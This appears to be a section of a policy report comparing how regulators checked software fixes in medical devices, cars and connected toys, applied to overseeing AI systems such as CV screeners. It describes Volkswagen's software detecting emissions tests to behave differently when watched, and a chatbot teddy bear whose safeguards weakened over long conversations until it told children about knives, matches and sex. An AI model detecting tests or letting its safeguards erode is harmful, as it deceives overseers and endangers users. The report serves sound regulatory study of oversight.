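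In the United States, Philips runs a monitoring service for patients with suspected heart problems, who wear a sensor at home for several weeks. Software receives the recordings and passes suspicious rhythms to technicians, who alert the doctor. Between July 2022 and July 2024, the software failed to pass on some of these rhythms, including dangerous ones. The FDA reported two deaths and 109 injuries in connection with the fault.

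The problem may have lasted two years partly because doctors who received no alert had good reason to think their patients were well. As in most US recalls, the manufacturer began the correction and the regulator then classified it. In early 2025 the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Patients did not have to return anything, because the fault was in the company's own software.

A regular check could have exposed this fault much sooner. Each month, the company could have taken a random sample of the recordings it already had, had a technician look for dangerous rhythms, and counted how many had led to an alert. Inspectors could ask the provider of any AI system that raises alarms to run the same kind of check on cases where the system raised no alarm.

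### Planned updates in the United States

Medical device software changes often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of AI-enabled radiology devices authorised in the US had received software version updates. A significant change normally needs a new FDA review, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave a mediocre model unchanged.

In December 2022 Congress created a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts. For the brain-scan program they might look like this:

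1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on scans from more hospitals and adapt it to a second make of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** It will test each new version on 1,000 scans that it has not used for training. It will release the version only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds overall and 92% in every age group. The protocol also covers how it will collect data, inform hospitals and return to the old version if something goes wrong.
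3. **Impact assessment.** It explains the benefits and risks of each change, including what could happen when several changes combine, and how the tests control those risks.

The manufacturer cannot use the plan to change what the device is for. It would need a new review if it wanted the program to find tumours too, or to clear scans that no radiologist would read. It would also need one if it departed from the protocol, for instance by lowering the 95% threshold because the latest version reached only 94%.

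A plan can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a version below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each one, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data for each.

There is no official count of the manufacturers that use such plans. The FDA authorised nearly all the devices in the recall studies while the plans were still new. It had authorised 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, before it issued the final guidance. So there is no evidence yet on whether devices with a plan have fewer recalls. In Europe, the Medical Device Coordination Group expects future EU guidance to build on work by an international forum of device regulators. Authorities could use the American three-part structure for the planned changes that the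 AI Act exempts from a new assessment.

### What carries over to other AI systems

The duty to report trends would transfer well to AI systems. A provider of CV screeners could calculate the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates every month and tell the authority if it grew by more than chance would explain. Legislators would have to amend the AI Act to make this compulsory, but the Commission could include it in the voluntary template for monitoring plans due in 2027. Reporting near misses would help too, such as when a recruiter overrules the screener because it rejected an obviously suitable applicant.

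Device regulators have also had to decide when an update ends the relief for older products, a question the AI Act leaves open. Devices certified under the old directives can stay on sale for a transitional period if their design and purpose do not change significantly. In 2020, the Medical Device Coordination Group published flowcharts for deciding whether a change is significant. Broadly, correcting a bug or closing a security hole is not, but adding a new algorithm or diagnostic function is. AI authorities could agree on a similar chart before December 2027, but it would also have to cover retraining on new data, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its algorithm.

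Other practices depend on conditions that hospitals meet and most employers do not, most importantly that errors are usually discovered. If a program misses a bleed, the patient gets worse and a later scan shows it. An applicant rejected by screening software never does the job, so nobody learns whether she would have done it well.

Hospitals also keep records that can be reviewed later. In Germany, doctors must keep patient files for ten years after treatment ends, while the AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for only six months. In a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, described by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers read records of 1,469 consultations and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them. In 67 cases the advice had reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, so counting harmful advice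 alone would have overstated the harm to patients. An authority could not do either kind of study on a CV-screening system if the employer had deleted the rejected CVs.

Trained users are a weaker safeguard than they seem, given how far biased advice misled the clinicians in the randomised study. But a radiologist still looks at every scan and is qualified to disagree with the program, whereas a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 200 CVs has no chance to disagree about the other 180.

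Medical devices differ from recruitment software mainly in how easily users can notice a failure. Germany requires health professionals to report suspected serious incidents with devices, and the AI Act will likewise require employers to report serious incidents that they notice. But a nurse can see a patient collapse, while an employer would have to compare hundreds of rankings to see that anything was wrong. Authorities will therefore need to test recruitment software themselves rather than rely on such reports.

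Credit scoring lies in between. A bank learns from years of records which borrowers fail to repay, so it can check the scores of people who received a loan. It can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a small random sample of them.

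## Earlier cases: vehicles and connected consumer products

Regulators of cars and consumer goods have dealt with faulty or deceptive software for more than a decade. In several cases the manufacturer, like the provider of the CV screener, could send a repair to every product within days. The regulator then had to find out whether the repair worked, and several repairs were inadequate.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

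Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the test. During the test, it ran the controls for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* says the purpose was to save fuel.

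Outsiders discovered the difference when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The researchers could see that something was wrong without access to the software.

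California's air regulator asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and began recalling cars for a software update in December 2014. The regulator then tested updated cars itself, in the laboratory and on the road, and found that they still emitted far too much. In September 2015, while US regulators were refusing to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software designed to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software. If California had accepted the update based on Volkswagen's own figures, the deception could have lasted much longer.

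European type approval, the official check of a vehicle model before sale, had failed to detect the software. A manufacturer could apply to any member state's authority for an approval that covered the whole EU, and it chose and paid the laboratory that ran the tests. The test sequence was public and lasted about 20 minutes, so software could easily recognise it. Authorities rarely tested cars already on sale. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no European authority looked for prohibited software.

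The European repair caused a second dispute. In October 2015 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority ordered a recall of about 2.4 million cars, and it approved Volkswagen's new software. The update no longer detected the test, but it reduced exhaust cleaning at outside temperatures below 15°C or above 33°C. In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held that this temperature window was also a "defeat device", the legal term for a function that weakens emission controls in normal use. EU law forbids such a device if it would have to operate for most of the year. Temperatures below 15°C are common in Germany, so the official repair that many owners had installed was of doubtful legality.

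### Minimum numbers of vehicle tests

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which has applied since September 2020, was the main response to the scandal. According to the European Parliament's summary, each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five tests. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year, roughly the number of new cars in Germany, must carry out at least 70 tests. A country that registers 60,000 must carry out at least five, although the ratio alone would require only one or two.

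When authorities choose which vehicles to check, they must consider established principles of risk assessment, substantiated complaints and test results from recognised outside organisations, so a study like West Virginia University's can now formally influence their choice. The regulation also requires a strict separation between the authorities that approve vehicles and those that check them later. The Commission can test vehicles itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Market surveillance authorities can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms, without the AI Act's condition that they first exhaust other evidence. Under separate emissions rules, new car models have had to pass a road test since September 2017.

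Seventy tests cover only a small share of the models and engine variants on sale in a large country, and an authority could meet the quota by picking easy cases. But anyone can check whether a member state has met the quota, whereas the AI Act sets no minimum number of tests.

### Tesla's Autopilot

US vehicle law is closer to the AI Act's self-assessment than to type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects after sale.

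Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation, describes an analysis of 956 crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them, for instance because they had too little data or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

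- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.

Drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

An authority that relied on complaints alone would have missed most of these crashes, because only 12 of the 467 appear in the file as complaints to NHTSA. Tesla's own reports covered 259, and 421 came from media reports or from a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving such systems. Many crashes came from more than one source.

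NHTSA also examined the cars and compared Autopilot with rival systems. It concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, which it carried out by remote update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five changes in the update. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models and monitored drivers more strictly both just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to switch the system on with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this option, if a driver accidentally overrode the steering, the cruise control would also switch off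 and the car would slow noticeably.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, across all three groups. Its engineers had tested the update with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who switched it on could switch it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it.

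Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of looking for the smallest remedy it could get away with (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). NHTSA's letter doesn't prove that motive, but a safety repair that drivers have to find in a menu is hard to defend.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But a car with the update can still crash in the same way as before.

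The count of 20 crashes is not enough to judge how well the update worked, because it depends on how far people drove. If the old software would have averaged 25 crashes over the same distance, 20 would be a fifth fewer, but even if the update had no effect, chance would produce 20 or fewer about 19% of the time. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked how many warnings the cars had displayed and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the new option would prevent.

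NHTSA has since investigated Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The probe in the title is a separate case, which NHTSA closed after Tesla updated the software.

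### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns its cars and can update all of them without involving a customer. In this respect it is more like the provider of an online CV screener than Tesla is. Its recalls often record a repair it has already made. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with a software fault that could cause them to hit gates and chains across the road. Waymo had begun replacing that software in November 2024.

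**School buses.** In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release in August 2025 introduced a fault in its cars. The cars already had a function to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

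Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to declare a recall. Without the recall, there would have been no public description of the fault to compare with later events.

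Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while pupils were getting on.

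The update may have fixed the fault Waymo had described, but cars could still pass a stopped bus for a different reason. An authority that checked only the corrected code would have missed this.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began an inquiry into whether the school-bus remedy was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only where there is a camera or a police officer. Waymo's own records of how often its cars met a stopped bus, and what they did, would be better evidence.

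Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin that morning. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people make this mistake before deciding on the recall, and the company says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A provider of recruitment software could argue that human recruiters are biased too. NHTSA has not treated a good average as an excuse for a specific fault that the manufacturer can correct, and a market surveillance authority could take the same view.

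**Closed freeway lanes.** In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area at least 13 times. Some drove past closure signs and others between traffic cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

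It did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no fix on 30 November, so Waymo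 kept its cars off freeways.

Taking a system out of the situations it handles badly is a sensible first step because it works at once and is easy to check, but it doesn't fix the fault. When Waymo recalled cars earlier in 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it restricted them in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. If the CV screener's provider suspended it for some types of job, a market surveillance authority could likewise record the suspension as interim and require a report on the final remedy, so that the provider could not quietly lift the restriction later.

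### Dolls, watches and phones

**Cayla.** My Friend Cayla was a doll that answered children's questions. It sent their speech by Bluetooth to a phone app, which searched the internet for a reply. Consumer groups showed in December 2016 that a stranger nearby could connect to the doll without a password, then listen to the child or speak through the toy. A law student at Saarland University then argued that the doll was an illegal transmitter under German telecommunications law, according to Spirit Legal's *Cayla as an illegal eavesdropping device?*

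The Bundesnetzagentur (2017) agreed and banned the doll in February 2017. The agency stopped shops from selling the doll and told parents to destroy the ones they had, according to *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017). The case needed little testing because German law prohibits devices that look like everyday objects and can secretly transmit sound. The agency did not have to prove that anyone had spied on a child. A password would probably not have prevented the ban, because the doll would still have contained a hidden microphone and transmitter.

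The ban had limited reach because it rested on a German law. In its statement *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*, the European consumer organisation BEUC had to appeal to other countries to follow. In November 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) used the same approach against children's watches with a listening function, after finding that parents were using them to eavesdrop on lessons.

In February 2019 Iceland, which takes part in the EU's alert system, reported a serious risk from the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch from the German company ENOX. The watch's app exchanged unencrypted data with a server, and the server did not check who was requesting data. Anyone with modest technical skill could find out where a child had been, call the child or make the watch dial another number. The measure listed in the alert was a recall from users.

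Finding this required testing the security of the server as well as the watch. ENOX objected that the watch had passed a Bundesnetzagentur test the year before. Both authorities could have been right, because a watch without a secret listening function can still have an insecure server. The EU's radio equipment rules also had no specific cybersecurity requirements in force for such products until August 2025.

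**The iPhone 12.** The French radio frequency agency, ANFR, regularly buys phones from shops and has a laboratory measure how much radio energy the body absorbs from them. In September 2023 it ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 in France. When the phone was held in the hand or carried in a pocket, the user's body absorbed 5.74 watts per kilogram of tissue, above the limit of 4. Apple also had to fix the phones it had already sold or recall them.

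Apple attributed the result to the French test method. The phone allows a slightly stronger signal when it detects that it is lying on a table, away from anybody. In the test, the phone lay still against a model of the body, and the software apparently mistook this for a table. Volkswagen's software reduced exhaust emissions when it detected a test, whereas Apple's seems to have strengthened the phone's signal by mistake. An inspector who sees a system behave unusually under test should therefore not assume that the provider is cheating.

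Apple wrote an update that switched the function off in France. ANFR tested it, confirmed that the phone now met the limit and allowed sales to resume. In early 2025, more than a year after the update became available in France, the Commission supported the French measure, and Apple said it would extend the update to the rest of the EU.

**Toys with chatbots.** The newest connected toys generate their own answers. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of several, including Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that used an OpenAI model. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual practices. Its safeguards weakened in longer conversations, so it could have passed a five-minute test with a list of questions.

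OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys for a safety review, then resumed sales within weeks. OpenAI, as the model's supplier, acted as the enforcer and could disable the toy's answers without a recall. The public had no evidence beyond FoloToy's own statement that the review had fixed the problem. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys, but it does not apply until August 2030.

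### How the authorities checked the repairs

| Case | Main evidence | Remedy | Check on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Independent road tests | Software update, with a small part added to some engines | California retested cars and rejected the first update |
| Tesla Autopilot | Crash reports and NHTSA's own tests | Remote update | NHTSA tested cars and demanded data on their use |
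| Waymo, school buses | Media reports, bus cameras, company monitoring | Remote update | Cameras recorded new violations |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Incidents on freeways | Remote update, later a stop to freeway trips | More incidents after the update |
| Cayla | The doll's features and a legal argument | Sales ban | No repair to check |
| ENOX watch | Security test | Recall | No repair to check |
| iPhone 12 | Laboratory test of phones from shops | Software update | ANFR repeated its test |
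| Kumma | Consumer group's test | Suspension of sales | FoloToy's own review |

Testing by outsiders or authorities decided more of these cases than documents did. Documents mattered most after an investigation had begun, when NHTSA wanted to know how Tesla had designed its remedy. NHTSA is now running a purely document-based check on the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026 NHTSA asked what process and technical data Tesla had relied on to certify the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An authority would do much the same if it examined a CV screener's technical documentation.

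Individual complaints mattered less than one might expect. The school district in Austin was effective because it used cameras on its buses to count every violation, which was more like continuous testing than a complaint. A trade union or job portal could do something similar for job applicants by collecting results from many of them.

ANFR's remedy was the easiest to verify because it could repeat the same test against a fixed limit. For driverless cars, an authority has to wait for rare situations to come up. If cars meet 300 closed lanes without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (by the rule of three, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials). A few months without a mistake therefore prove little unless the authority knows how many closed lanes the cars encountered.

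An authority also needs to know which version each product runs. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to keep records of software versions and to tell the approval authority before releasing an update that affects anything the authority has approved. The CV screener's provider could supply a similar record of when each employer received the repaired model.

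The authority could retest the repaired screener with paired names on new CVs. In the first test, the screener shortlisted only Thomas in 30 of 500 pairs and only Anna in 12, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. Suppose the figures after the repair are 20 and 18, a gap of 0.4 points. The improvement of 3.2 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. If the second test used 2,000 pairs and found the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 2.8 points, and chance would no longer be a likely explanation.

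The authority should also repeat the test after later updates. Tesla changed part of its fix within months of releasing it, and a provider that updates its screener every few weeks could undo a fix without noticing.
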